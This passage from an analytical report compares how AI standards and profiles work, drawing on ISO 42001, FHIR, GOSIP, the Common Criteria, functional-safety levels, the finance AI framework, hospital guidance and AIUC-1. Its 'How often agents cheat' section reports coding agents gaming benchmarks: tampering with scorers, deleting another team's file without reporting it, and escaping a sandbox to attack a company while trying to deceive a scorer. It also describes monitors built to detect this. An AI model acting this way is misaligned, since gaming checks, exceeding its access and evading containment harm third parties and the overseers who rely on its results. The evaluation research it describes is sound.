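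Good management might lead to better products, which would make a certificate indirect evidence of performance. ISO's procedures do not establish whether it does. Proposers of a new standard must estimate its benefits and costs before anyone has used it. ISO/IEC 42001 is also only three years old, so there has been little time to observe how well certified companies' products perform.

A simple comparison between certified and uncertified companies could mislead, because well-run companies may be more likely to seek certification. Suppose there are 100 suppliers of triage tools. Tools from the 50 well-run suppliers miss 3% of urgent patients, and tools from the 50 badly run suppliers miss 7%. Suppose also that 30 of the well-run suppliers but only 10 of the badly run ones obtain a certificate, and that certification doesn't change the tools.

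The certified suppliers' tools would miss 4% of urgent patients on average, and the uncertified suppliers' tools about 5.7%. A hospital with no better information would be right to prefer a certified supplier, even though certification had not prevented any errors. But if a regulator made certification compulsory because of these figures, the tools would not improve. All 100 suppliers would have a certificate, the average miss rate would be 5%, and hospitals could no longer use certification to identify suppliers whose tools were likely to be better.

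Researchers could estimate the effect of certification more accurately by measuring the same suppliers' tools before and after certification and comparing the change with that in tools from similar suppliers that had not sought a certificate. They would need to count missed patients the same way for every tool, and ISO/IEC 42001 does not specify a method for this.

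## How interoperability, security and functional-safety profiles worked

ISO's management-system standards stayed similar to one another partly because they set no tests or limits for products. Profiles that constrain products are a closer precedent for AI evaluation. Engineers have written them for health records, computer networks, security products and safety equipment, but only some kept a common core intact.

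### Health records that software can check

HL7, a standards organisation for health data, publishes FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), which defines base records for things such as patients, procedures and measurements. HL7 calls FHIR a "platform specification" because health systems differ too much to use it without adapting it, which they do by writing profiles.

The base patient record has to suit maternity wards, national identity registries and veterinary clinics, so almost every field in it is optional. Study Corner's online lesson *Profiles, Extensions, and StructureDefinition* points out that two valid patient records can therefore have almost no completed fields in common.

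FHIR gives each field a minimum and a maximum number of entries. The base patient record allows any number of names, including none. A hospital's profile could require exactly one name, and software would then reject a record without one. A profile can also restrict a field to codes from a fixed list, so software doesn't have to interpret free text. The table shows how FHIR limits these changes.

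| Base rule | Changes a profile may make | Changes a profile may not make |
|---|---|---|
| At most one entry | Require exactly one, or rule the field out | Allow several |
| Exactly one entry | None | Make the field optional, or rule it out |
| Only codes from a required list | Allow only some codes on the list | Allow codes from outside the list |
| Codes from an example list | Substitute a local list, or make a list compulsory | None |

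A FHIR profile can drop elements that the base record leaves optional, but not those it requires. Every record that satisfies a profile therefore also satisfies the base, which avoids the main danger of letting users select among a core's requirements. Two profiles can still be incompatible. If a hospital's profile requires a date of birth and a research profile prohibits it to protect privacy, both are consistent with the base, but no record can satisfy both.

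The base record for a measurement can hold any number of components, each with a code and a value. The blood pressure profile, for example, requires one component for systolic pressure and one for diastolic, and fixes the code for each. The triage tool could then find the systolic pressure in a record from any hospital that used the profile.

A profile can't rename or add fields. New information has to go into an extension, which has its own web address and a definition of where it may appear. HL7 also requires that software can safely process a record without knowing the profile. For example, a hospital can't use a profile to make every procedure record mean "this never happened", because another hospital that didn't know the profile would read the same records as completed operations. To record that an operation did not take place, the hospital has to include a special extension in each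 record that explicitly changes the record's meaning.

AI profiles could follow the same rule. In the invented standard described earlier, the credit profile counted scoring an applicant without income data as a failure. A report under that profile would have to state this definition beside the failure rate. Otherwise, a reader from a hospital might think the rate was the share of lending decisions that were wrong.

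Software can check most of these rules. It can find a missing name, an unknown code, or a profile that loosens the base record's rules. HL7 acknowledges that software can't check whether a profile's rewritten description of a field still agrees with the original. It also can't check whether a nurse measured the blood pressure properly.

FHIR also lets profile writers mark a field as one that systems must "support". The base standard doesn't define the word, but HL7 requires anyone who uses the mark to specify what support means, such as storing the field, displaying it or using it in a calculation. An AI core could likewise require profile writers to give a figure whenever they mention an acceptable error rate.

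### Network standards with too many options

In the 1980s, governments wanted to buy computers from competing suppliers and connect them. The Open Systems Interconnection (OSI) standards were supposed to make this possible, but they allowed many options, some of them incompatible. *Explaining the Role of GOSIP* (Cerf and Mills, 1990) gives this as the reason the US government needed a profile.

One of the choices was between connection-oriented and connectionless network services. A connection-oriented service sets up a path before sending data, like a telephone call, while a connectionless service sends each packet separately, like a letter. Two products could both follow OSI standards and still be unable to communicate directly because they supported different services.

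Suppose a standard leaves five such choices open, with two incompatible options for each, and every product supports only one option per choice. The standard then allows 2⁵ = 32 combinations. If two suppliers choose at random, the probability that their products match is 1 in 32. A profile that fixes four of the choices raises it to 1 in 2, and fixing all five makes a match certain. Real suppliers had better chances because they could talk to each other or support both options, but supporting every option costs money.

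The US profile, GOSIP, specified an OSI configuration for federal agencies to buy. It reduced the number of choices but left some open. NIST's guide for federal buyers discussed options for file transfer, electronic messages, remote terminals and network technology. NIST's *FIPS PUB 146-1* (1991) kept all the protocols in the original profile and added more to provide new services.

NIST's guide also distinguished conformance testing from interoperability testing. A conformance test compares one product with the specification, and an interoperability test checks whether two products work together. NIST planned to use public registers to verify suppliers' claims of conformance and to record separately which conforming products had worked together. The distinction mattered because the first conformance tests could not be fully relied on. Soon after GOSIP became compulsory, Tech Monitor reported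 a NIST warning that they might be incomplete or even flawed.

The US government stopped requiring OSI products in 1995, when the internet's protocols were already widely used. The number of options can't fully explain OSI's failure, because the internet's protocols had other advantages, including working software that many universities ran.

An AI standard could repeat the mistake if its scoring rules let suppliers of coding agents report either a single-attempt success rate or a pass@5 score. Two suppliers could then both conform while reporting results that a buyer couldn't compare. To prevent this, the profile would have to specify one measure or require both.

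AI evaluation also needs an equivalent of the interoperability test. A standards body could give two laboratories the same triage tool and the same patient records, then compare their reports. If both laboratories followed the standard correctly but one found a sensitivity of 97% and the other 91%, the standard would not be specific enough.

### Security certificates that other countries accept

Governments that buy firewalls or smart cards face this problem of getting laboratories to agree. Many use the Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408), an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products.

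A protection profile lists the security requirements for a type of product, such as a firewall. The maker of a particular firewall writes a security target, which sets out the claims a laboratory will evaluate. If the laboratory finds that the product meets them, a national authority issues a certificate.

Some products have features that others of the same type lack. Profile writers can cover these features in a module that attaches to a base profile, so they don't have to write a new profile for every combination. The official list in Common Criteria's *Collaborative Protection Profiles (cPP) and Supporting Documents (SD)* includes a module for unlocking a device by biometric verification, such as a fingerprint check. A module can have more than one base, and a revised ISO/IEC draft makes the rules for specifying these bases more precise.

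Modules would suit AI systems that don't belong to a single sector. A standards body could write one module for agents that run commands and attach it to a profile for banking software, medical software or games. Each base profile would cover the harm that matters in its field, and the module would add the same tests for destructive actions to every profile.

The Common Criteria also grade how thorough an evaluation is, using seven evaluation assurance levels (EALs). ISO/IEC label the lowest level, EAL1, "functionally tested" and the next, EAL2, "structurally tested". At higher levels, evaluators examine more of the design and try harder to break the product's security. A firewall with few security functions can still be evaluated at a high level, so buyers need to look at the profile as well as the level.

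A maker that sells in several countries would rather pay for one evaluation than repeat it in each. Under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA), participating countries accept certain certificates from one another. The 2000 version covered levels up to EAL4. In September 2012 the CCRA Management Committee met in Paris and agreed on a different approach, which it describes in its *CCRA Vision Statement* (2012). Governments, makers and laboratories would write "collaborative" protection profiles together. Where no such profile existed, countries would recognise certificates only up to EAL2.

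All the participating nations supported the new profiles, which they expected to make evaluations more repeatable and comparable. Two disagreed with the EAL2 limit, but the countries ratified the new arrangement in September 2014. According to *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, the arrangement covers certificates that strictly follow a collaborative profile, other certificates up to EAL2, and certificates for the profiles themselves. It also covers the maker's procedures for fixing flaws.

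atsec's *Programming the Evaluation Robot* (2012) gives an evaluation laboratory's view of the reasons. It infers that some nations no longer trusted other nations' certificates at the levels they had accepted before, and it blames the committee for failing to establish a sufficiently high common standard of evaluation. Higher levels probably made the problem worse because they depend more on an evaluator's judgement. Two laboratories may agree on whether a login screen rejects a wrong password, but disagree on whether a complicated design has a hidden weakness.

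The collaborative profiles come with supporting documents on how laboratories should carry out the evaluation. The countries had shared a catalogue of requirements and a general method for years, but they accepted deeper evaluations from abroad only if they had also agreed in detail how to test that type of product. This suggests that standardising methods and reports is not enough, at least where a buyer has to rely on an unfamiliar laboratory. A detailed report would help a foreign hospital understand how a laboratory had tested the triage tool, but it might not persuade the hospital to skip its own tests.

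atsec (2012) points out that, when a product has no collaborative profile, the limit also stops governments from sharing the cost of evaluation above EAL2, even if they need a more thorough check. This is hardest on new types of product. Yi Mao, whom atsec quotes, argues that vendors' products may fail to comply with any collaborative profile as "a consequence of their own innovation". Coding agents change faster than most security products did in 2012. If countries accepted only results under a jointly written profile, the newest agents would often need separate tests in each country.

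Recognition can also fail when a region sets up its own certification scheme. Eurosmart (2023), an industry association, complained that the EU's draft cybersecurity scheme had no provisions for recognising protection profiles already recognised outside the EU.

### One safety standard, two scales

Functional safety concerns equipment that must work correctly to keep people safe, such as a system that closes a valve when the pressure in a chemical tank rises too high. IEC 61508 is the general standard for such systems when they use electronics or software. A draft of its third edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), lists developing sector standards as a main goal. Companies can also apply IEC 61508 directly where their sector has no standard.

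The process industry uses IEC 61511, machinery makers use IEC 62061 and car makers use ISO 26262. *Assessment of the ISO 26262 Standard, "Road Vehicles* (Van Eikema Hommes, 2012) describes ISO 26262 as an adaptation of IEC 61508.

IEC 61508 grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL). Each level sets a range for how often a function may fail dangerously, expressed as a probability per demand for functions that rarely have to act and as a frequency per hour for those that act often or continuously.

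| Level | Rare use: dangerous failures per demand | Frequent or continuous use: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Suppose the pressure in the chemical tank becomes dangerous once every ten years, and the company will tolerate an explosion at most once every 5,000 years. The shut-off system may then fail on at most one demand in 500, a probability of 0.002, which is in the range for SIL 2. If the pressure became dangerous every year, the limit would be one failure in 5,000 demands, and the system would need to meet SIL 3.

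IEC 61508 does not specify which safety integrity level (SIL) a function needs or how to determine it, because that requires knowledge of the sector. The core defines the scale, and the choice of level is a hook for each sector to fill in. According to Analog Devices' *Functional Safety for Integrated Circuits*, machinery and factory automation do not use SIL 4 because an accident there typically endangers at most one person. Nuclear power and railways use it because an accident could injure hundreds or thousands. A sector can therefore use only part of the scale without changing what any level means.

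Engineers cannot confirm the higher levels by testing alone. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a function fails less than once in ten million hours takes about 30 million hours without a failure, or roughly 3,400 years for a single device. For hardware, engineers calculate failure rates from component data. The IEC draft says that nobody can generally quantify the likelihood of "systematic" failures, which come from mistakes in design or software. It still lets a company claim to have met the target if it has followed all the requirements. For software, a SIL is therefore largely a judgement about the development process, even though the standard expresses it as a failure rate.

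This limits what AI evaluators can borrow from the scale, because most errors of an AI model are systematic. The draft sorts AI software into technology classes. It applies unchanged to class I and with additional requirements from ISO/IEC TS 22440 to class II. For class III, the safety levels apply only to the hardware that runs the software. IEC (2026) closed the vote on the third edition in November 2026, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

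The triage tool also shows why the unit used for the failure rate matters. If the tool misses 5% of urgent patients, its failure rate per demand is 0.05, which looks like SIL 1. But if 20 urgent patients arrive each day, it misses one a day on average, or about 0.04 an hour, which is roughly 4,000 times the upper limit for SIL 1. The hourly scale applies to a tool in constant use, although some misses will do no harm because a nurse notices the patient.

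Car makers use automotive safety integrity levels, or ASILs, which run from A to D. Engineers choose the level by classifying each hazard in three ways:

- **Severity**, from S1 for light or moderate injuries to S3 for injuries that people may not survive.
- **Exposure**, from E1 to E4, according to how often the car is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous.
- **Controllability**, from C1, where at least 99% of drivers could avoid the harm, to C3, where fewer than 90% could.

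ISO 26262 combines the classes in a table whose entries follow a sum. If the three class numbers add up to 7, the hazard is ASIL A. A total of 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D. Below 7, ordinary quality management is enough.

Suppose a software fault can turn the steering wheel while a car is travelling at high speed. A crash could be fatal (S3), cars often travel at high speed (E4) and few drivers could react in time (C3), so the hazard is ASIL D. If the motor were so weak that almost any driver could hold the wheel straight, controllability would be C1 and the hazard would fall to ASIL B, even if the fault occurred just as often.

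Assigning these classes requires judgement. Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* explains that a professional society of automotive engineers was drafting more explicit guidance because engineers have to make so many assumptions. The guidance would narrow the range of reasonable answers, but engineers would still have to make assumptions.

ISO 26262 also sets numerical targets for random hardware faults, which might seem to provide a way to convert ASILs into SILs. One target limits dangerous failures per hour. Another sets a minimum coverage, the share of faults that are harmless or caught by a safety mechanism. The table shows the SIL that IEC 61508 would associate with each target for a complex part without a backup.

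| Automotive level | Failures per hour | SIL by failure rate | Coverage | SIL by coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASIL A | No target | – | No target | – |
| ASIL B | Below 10⁻⁷ | SIL 3 | 90% | SIL 2 |
| ASIL C | Below 10⁻⁷ | SIL 3 | 97% | SIL 2 |
| ASIL D | Below 10⁻⁸ | SIL 4 | 99% | SIL 3 |

The two methods give different answers at every level that has targets. Even the hourly figures are not quite equivalent, because ISO 26262 counts some combinations of two faults that IEC 61508 leaves out. As a rule of thumb, engineers often treat ASIL D as roughly SIL 3, partly because SIL 4 generally requires backup systems that ISO 26262 doesn't demand, but there is no official conversion. The Association for Advancing Automation's *When automotive safety meets machinery safety* warns that the levels are not interchangeable, since the standards derive and validate them differently. ISO 26262's rule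 for components built before their vehicle is known does not convert the levels either.

Machinery also has a second scale, but it causes less trouble because both scales measure the same quantity. ISO 13849 uses performance levels from a to e, which, like SILs, correspond to ranges of dangerous failures per hour. Level d covers the same range as SIL 2, and level e the same range as SIL 3. IEC has published guidance on using the two machinery standards together, including a comparison of their levels.

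The car industry had good reasons to consider the driver, because drivers can sometimes correct a fault, while people who live near a chemical plant can't do anything about a broken valve. The industry's own scale probably serves car makers better than a general one would. The drawback mainly affects companies that want to sell the same part for cars and factory machines.

### What kept the core intact

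These cases are too few to prove which rules preserve a common core, and laws and market power also affected their outcomes. But the cases do suggest four conditions that an AI standard could include from the start.

Profiles need to leave few options open for any one use. FHIR's base records contain far more options than GOSIP did, but a good FHIR profile settles them for a particular exchange of data. Adding layers of profiles does not always help. HL7 describes a hierarchy of agreements, from international to national, clinical and institutional, and warns that people struggle to understand deep stacks. A lower profile can even contradict the one above it, so that no record can satisfy both. For AI, a core, a sector profile and perhaps a technology module would already be a lot for a small supplier to follow.

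Software should be able to check as many of the rules as possible. Suppose the supplier whose triage tool missed six of 200 urgent patients enters 4% as the upper bound on its miss rate. A program could recalculate the bound, find the error and reject the report before a human assessor looked at it. The assessor could then concentrate on what the program can't check, such as whether the 200 patients resembled those who arrive at night.

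Someone also has to maintain a registry of profiles. Every FHIR profile has a web address, and HL7's *US Core Implementation Guide* requires servers to list the address of each of its profiles they claim to follow. Declaring profiles prevents confusion and saves work. HL7 gives the example of a system that can use only 1% of a laboratory's reports. If the laboratory didn't declare which reports followed the relevant profile, the system would have to receive and check 100 times as many reports as it needed. Common Criteria's registry separates collaborative profiles whose supporting documents have passed review from those still awaiting it, and countries have agreed to recognise evaluations only under the first group.

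A registry for AI should show which edition of the core each profile uses, because committees revise their documents at different times. EE World's *What's the difference between IEC 61508 and 61511 and ISO 26262* lists sector standards from 2016, 2018 and 2021 alongside their parent, IEC 61508, from 2010. Revisions can repair these gaps, as in 2021, when IEC brought the machinery standard's definitions back into line with those of IEC 61508.

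The last condition is a limit on extensions. FHIR lets a hospital add information but not change the meaning of shared fields. The car industry replaced the shared scale instead of adding to it. It could have used severity, exposure and controllability to decide which SIL a hazard required, because IEC 61508 lets each sector choose that method. Parts suppliers would then have had one scale for cars and factory machines. An AI core could let each sector decide how serious a failure is, but require every sector to use the same format for reporting how often it happens: the number of failures in a stated number of trials.

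## What medicine, finance and coding agents now assess

Hospitals, banks and software companies have to count failures before they can report them in a common format. Most of the documents they now use check whether an organisation has suitable policies, staff and records, rather than count failures. The finance sector has built one directly on NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, and the body that accredits most US hospitals has written its own. A private standard for AI agents in general covers coding agents, and several groups measure how agents behave.

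### A finance profile with 230 objectives

On 19 February 2026 the US Treasury released the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework and a lexicon of AI terms. Its announcement, *Treasury Releases Two New Resources to Guide AI Use*, describes the framework as an adaptation of NIST's to the operations, regulation and consumer protection duties of financial firms. The financial sector largely wrote this sector profile itself. More than 100 financial organisations took part, from community banks to insurers, and the Cyber Risk Institute, a non-profit coalition of financial firms and trade associations, was a co-author.

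KPMG's *Deconstructing the Cyber Risk Institute FS AI RMF* (2026), written by consultants who contributed to the framework, explains the framework's structure. It keeps NIST's functions, categories and subcategories and adds "control objectives" beneath them, each a policy, process or step that a firm can carry out. Of the 230 objectives, 81 fall under "govern", 47 under "map", 59 under "measure" and 43 under "manage". The table shows three objectives beside the NIST text they extend. The wording of the first comes from KPMG, and the wording of the other two comes from a summary in Illinois Lawyer Now.

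| NIST subcategory | Finance objective: "The organization…" | What the objective adds |
|---|---|---|
| Govern 1.1: understand, manage and document legal requirements | 1.1.1: "identifies, monitors, and integrates applicable laws, regulations, contractual obligations, and sector requirements" | Contracts, and updates when the rules change |
| Govern 1.2: build the characteristics of trustworthy AI into policies | 1.2.3: "develops an AI Acceptable Use Policy" | A particular document that an assessor can ask to see |
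| Measure 2.10: examine and document privacy risk | 2.10.3: "establishes procedures for tracking and managing data subject consent" | A continuing task in place of a single finding |

All three objectives are easier to check than the text they extend, but none is specific to finance. A hospital also has contracts, must tell its staff what they may type into a chatbot, and must track patients' consent. Much of what the finance sector added could therefore have gone into the core.

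Other parts depend more on the sector. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* links the framework's bias testing to US laws on equal credit opportunity and credit reporting. A lender that tests its credit model for bias can use the results to look for breaches of those laws. A hospital would also test for bias, but it would consider different laws and outcomes. American Banker's *Treasury issues new AI risk tools for banks* reports that firms should also be able to shut down a system that performs inconsistently, which is more specific than NIST's general aim that systems "fail safely".

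The framework leaves firms to set important limits. Lowenstein Sandler notes that firms must define how explainable a model has to be, in proportion to its risk. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees US securities brokers, takes a similar approach to testing. According to Taft's *AI in the Crosshairs*, the regulator recommends that firms test generative AI for privacy, integrity, reliability and accuracy. It does not prescribe a test for any of these properties.

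### How a firm's stage decides what applies

A firm first completes a questionnaire that places it in one of four stages of AI adoption, and its stage determines how many of the 230 objectives it has to consider. FTI Consulting's *Banking's AI Rulebook* (2026) lists 21 objectives for the "initial" stage, 126 for "minimal", 193 for "evolving" and all 230 for "embedded".

Every stage includes the objectives of the stages below it, so any two firms that follow the framework share at least 21 objectives. NIST's own text does not ensure this overlap. A core that has to serve both small clinics and large hospital groups could use the same staged design.

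The stage, however, applies to the firm rather than to each system. The questionnaire has statements on six subjects, including business impact and the sensitivity of data. A firm starts with the statements for the most advanced stage and works down until a statement fits. A small credit union that uses AI only to approve loans automatically would probably be placed in the top stage and face all 230 objectives, because its system makes autonomous decisions with sensitive data. A much larger firm that uses AI only for minor internal tasks might face 126.

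FTI Consulting describes a hypothetical bank with a customer chatbot and a general-purpose AI assistant for its staff. The bank could place itself at the "minimal" stage of AI use. But if even one employee gives the assistant customer data, the bank may face more risk than that stage assumes, so FTI Consulting suggests choosing "evolving" to be safe, which adds 67 objectives. Since the bank assesses itself, it has a reason to prefer the lower stage, and two similar banks could reach different answers in good faith.

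A firm also can't answer the questionnaire properly until it knows where it uses AI, but making that inventory is itself one of the framework's tasks. FTI Consulting recommends starting with a rough inventory and improving it later.

The framework comes with a reference guide of more than 400 pages. For each objective, the guide gives five sample controls and four examples of evidence to help firms show that they have met it. Lowenstein Sandler expects examiners to ask who owns a control, which system enforces it and what evidence shows that it works. It also expects them to find a system log more persuasive than a written policy.

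The framework is voluntary, so this is a prediction about how supervisors will use it. Taft also thinks regulators could come to judge firms against it. The bank regulators' more lenient approach to their own model guidance, issued two months later, suggests otherwise.

NIST is preparing a profile on critical infrastructure that may overlap with this one. It announced a concept note for the profile in April 2026 on its web page *AI Risk Management Framework*. The US government counts both financial services and health care as critical infrastructure, so a bank could eventually have two profiles of the same core to follow, and someone would need to check that it could satisfy both.

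### Two sectors, two glossaries

The finance lexicon focuses on terms with "a specific meaning" in the sector's use of AI, according to the Treasury, as quoted by Cybersecurity Dive. American Banker describes it as an optional aid that regulators will not use to interpret rules or contracts. It should help a bank's lawyers and engineers understand each other, but it cannot settle a dispute between the bank and a supplier unless their contract adopts it.

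The Health Sector Coordinating Council (HSCC), an industry body that works with the US government on security, publishes a separate glossary for health care, the *AI Cyber Glossary*. Its term "adverse AI event" covers any injury to a patient in which an AI system played a part, as well as new dangers and near-misses that call for an investigation. The event does not have to involve an attack or a malicious person.

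Under that definition, the triage tool would cause an adverse event if it failed to flag a heart attack, even if a nurse noticed the mistake in time. Lending has no obvious equivalent. One borrower's default is not a near-miss, and lenders usually have no further record of applicants they wrongly refused. A common glossary could include the hospital's term, but lenders would have trouble counting anything under it.

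### Medicine certifies the hospital

The Joint Commission, a non-profit organisation, accredits most US hospitals. In September 2025 it published guidance on the responsible use of AI with the Coalition for Health AI, a group that includes health systems and technology companies. The guidance has seven elements:

- policies and a governance structure for AI
- patient privacy and transparency
- data security
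- continuing monitoring of quality
- confidential reporting of safety events
- assessment of risk and bias
- education and training.

The Coalition's playbooks explain how to put the guidance into practice, and the Joint Commission planned a voluntary certification for 2026 to go with them. The guidance, playbooks and certification all concern the hospital and how it uses AI, and do not establish that any particular AI product works well.

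A hospital using the triage tool would have to show, for example, that it had trained its nurses to use it and kept checking the results. A patient could not learn from the hospital's certificate whether the tool misses 2% or 10% of urgent cases. But the hospital is still worth assessing, because no inspection of the product alone would have revealed the earlier problem with missing vital signs on the night shift. The Joint Commission also has influence over hospitals, while the Food and Drug Administration regulates the devices they buy.

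At least five of the seven elements have a close counterpart in the finance framework: privacy, bias, incidents, monitoring after release, and policies on the use of AI. Among these, the two documents differ most on incidents. The finance objective that FTI Consulting cites covers a firm's own response, while the Joint Commission and the Coalition also want hospitals to share anonymously what they learn from safety events. A fault in a widely used triage tool might show up only as one or two odd cases at each hospital, so sharing reports could reveal it much sooner.

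### A clinical benchmark that assesses the model

OpenAI's medical benchmark HealthBench, published in May 2025, consists of 5,000 conversations about health, most of them between a user and an AI model. The model being tested writes the next reply in each conversation. A group of 262 doctors, who between them had practised in 60 countries, wrote criteria for judging the replies, and another AI model checks whether each reply meets them.

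Each criterion adds points for a good feature, such as advising someone with chest pain to call an ambulance, or subtracts them for a harmful one. The score for a conversation is the reply's total points divided by the maximum possible.

In an invented example, a user describes chest pain. A reply can earn 10 points for urging them to call an ambulance, 6 for explaining why and 4 for asking whether anyone is with them, and it loses 6 for recommending a dangerous dose of a drug. The first model only tells the user to call an ambulance, so it scores 10 out of 20, or 50%. The second also explains why but recommends the dangerous dose, so it gets the same score (10 + 6 − 6 = 10), although an emergency doctor would not regard the two replies as equally good.

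OpenAI's o3 scored 60% overall when the benchmark appeared, against 32% for the older GPT-4o. On a harder selection of 1,000 conversations, the best score was 32%, and GPT-5 raised it to 46% in August 2025. These results are several model generations old. They show fast progress, but the benchmark has no pass mark, so a hospital can't tell directly from the scores whether a model is good enough for its patients.

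HealthBench also includes a measure called worst-at-*k*, which takes the lowest score among *k* replies to the same conversation. It is the opposite of pass@*k*, which requires only one of *k* attempts to succeed. Pass@*k* suits an engineer who can discard bad attempts, but a patient may act on a single dangerous reply.

None of this would help much with the triage tool if it is a statistical model that estimates risk from vital signs. Such a model doesn't hold conversations, so the benchmark couldn't test it. Even within medicine, a performance test may suit only one kind of AI system.

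### Security controls and certificates for agents

Public standards for coding agents are at an earlier stage. In February 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative. It supports industry standards for agents, open-source protocols that let agents work with other systems, and research on agents' security and identity. The initiative organises future work and does not itself provide a way to assess agents.

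NIST also plans to publish Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS). An overlay adapts NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, to a particular kind of system, much as a sector profile adapts a core. The catalogue includes the principle of least privilege, which means giving users and programs only the access they need. An overlay might specify that a coding agent sent to fix a bug can edit the code but cannot open the customer database.

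A concept paper from August 2025 proposed five overlays, covering generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. NIST released an outline of the predictive AI overlay in January 2026, but the overlays for agents are still to come. The overlays differ by technology rather than industry, so the triage tool and the credit model would probably share the predictive AI overlay. The coding agent would use the single-agent overlay whether it worked for a hospital, a bank or a games studio.

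These overlays would have a narrower purpose than the finance framework because they deal with security. They would also build on a different core, NIST's security catalogue instead of its AI framework. A bank that used a coding agent might follow both the finance framework and an agent overlay. The two are compatible in principle, but the bank would have to work out where their requirements overlap.

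AIUC-1, a private standard, offers certification for AI agents that covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. Certification combines an audit of the company's controls with technical tests of the agent, which testers repeat during the year. These tests bring AIUC-1 closer to assessing a product than the finance framework or the Joint Commission's guidance. The standard applies to agents in general, so a company can seek certification for a customer-service bot or a coding agent.

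The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which developed AIUC-1, works on insurance for agents and so has an interest in how much damage they can do. In a submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors risks to the financial system, it suggested describing an agent's exposure with measures such as the value of the transactions it can start, the records it can reach, the number of institutions that rely on the same model, and the time needed to detect and reverse a mistake. The company wants sectors to use such measures "without creating a single universal metric".

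This would add information that failure rates leave out. Suppose a coding agent takes a destructive action in 0.5% of its runs at both a games studio and a bank. If the studio restores its data from a backup within an hour and the bank needs three days to reconcile its accounts, the bank has far more to lose from the same agent. For the triage tool, exposure could be the number of patients it assesses before a nurse can notice a fault. The figures would differ by field, but the same categories would work fairly well in each.

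### How often agents cheat

Coding benchmarks usually measure whether an agent finishes a task. Terminal-Bench, for example, gives an agent a task and a command line in an isolated environment, then runs tests on the result. An agent can sometimes pass these tests without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) adapts the benchmark to catch this by building opportunities to cheat into its tasks and using software to detect when an agent takes one. For example, a task might include a file of expected answers that the agent has no legitimate reason to open. Efroni used the benchmark to measure how often leading models cheat and whether warnings in the prompt reduce cheating, including tricks the warnings do not cover. The method does not rely on human inspectors or AI judges, both of which make mistakes, but it is less suited to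 finding tricks that nobody thought to plant.

On 1 December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker of its own tests. It covers 17 benchmarks, one of which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes that benchmark's design. Each model faces 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and the testers repeat each variant of a scenario five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. In one case, an agent had to free up space in a file store shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

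The tracker lists 20 models for this test. The table gives the rates for nine of them.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
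| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Only the large differences are convincing. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its exact rank among the better models is uncertain, but chance cannot plausibly explain the gap between 4% and 50%.

Each rate is an average over the 25 scenarios, so agents that cheat in different patterns can get the same score. An agent that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, as would one that cheated in 4% of its runs in every scenario. A company could make the first agent much safer by keeping it away from one kind of task, while the second might cheat anywhere. Gray Swan also publishes results for each environment, which a buyer should check before choosing an agent.

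There is also no limit that an agent has to meet. If a profile applied the 1% cap from the invented coding profile to cheating, an agent with an observed rate of 0.8% would need about 7,000 independent runs to bring its upper confidence bound below the cap. Enforcing a strict cap would require a much larger test than only telling good agents from bad ones.

Cheating on a test can also cause harm outside it. Faisal recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's scorer.

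Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that they do not end up in training data. It pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Its results are still more independent than a developer's report on its own model.

Other evaluators define cheating differently. Britain's AI Security Institute counts a model as cheating when it goes outside its task's scope or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. An AI monitor reads the record of each run and labels any cheating. The institute checked the monitor against examples people had identified by hand, and treats the monitor's results as a lower bound because it may miss some cases. If a monitor missed one cheating run in five and raised no false alarms, an observed rate of 4% would mean a true rate of 5%.

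### Which parts match

The documents and tests fall into two groups, so a fair comparison needs two tables with the same rows. The first table compares how the three fields assess governance, meaning an organisation's policies, responsibilities and controls.

| Governance | Finance: Treasury-backed framework | Medicine: Joint Commission guidance and certification | Coding agents: AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
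| Object assessed | The financial firm | The hospital | An agent and the company's controls around it |
| Unit of failure | A control objective that the firm has not met | A practice that the hospital lacks | A requirement that the company or agent does not meet |
| Evidence | Policies, logs and other records | Policies, monitoring and training records | Records and repeated technical tests |
| Threshold | Objectives for the firm's stage; no common error rate | No common error rate for AI products | Requirements for certification; no error rate shared with the other fields |
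| Assessor | The firm itself | The Joint Commission | An outside auditor and testers |
| Link to a core | Extends NIST's AI framework item by item | Has its own seven elements | Has its own requirements, with mappings to other frameworks |

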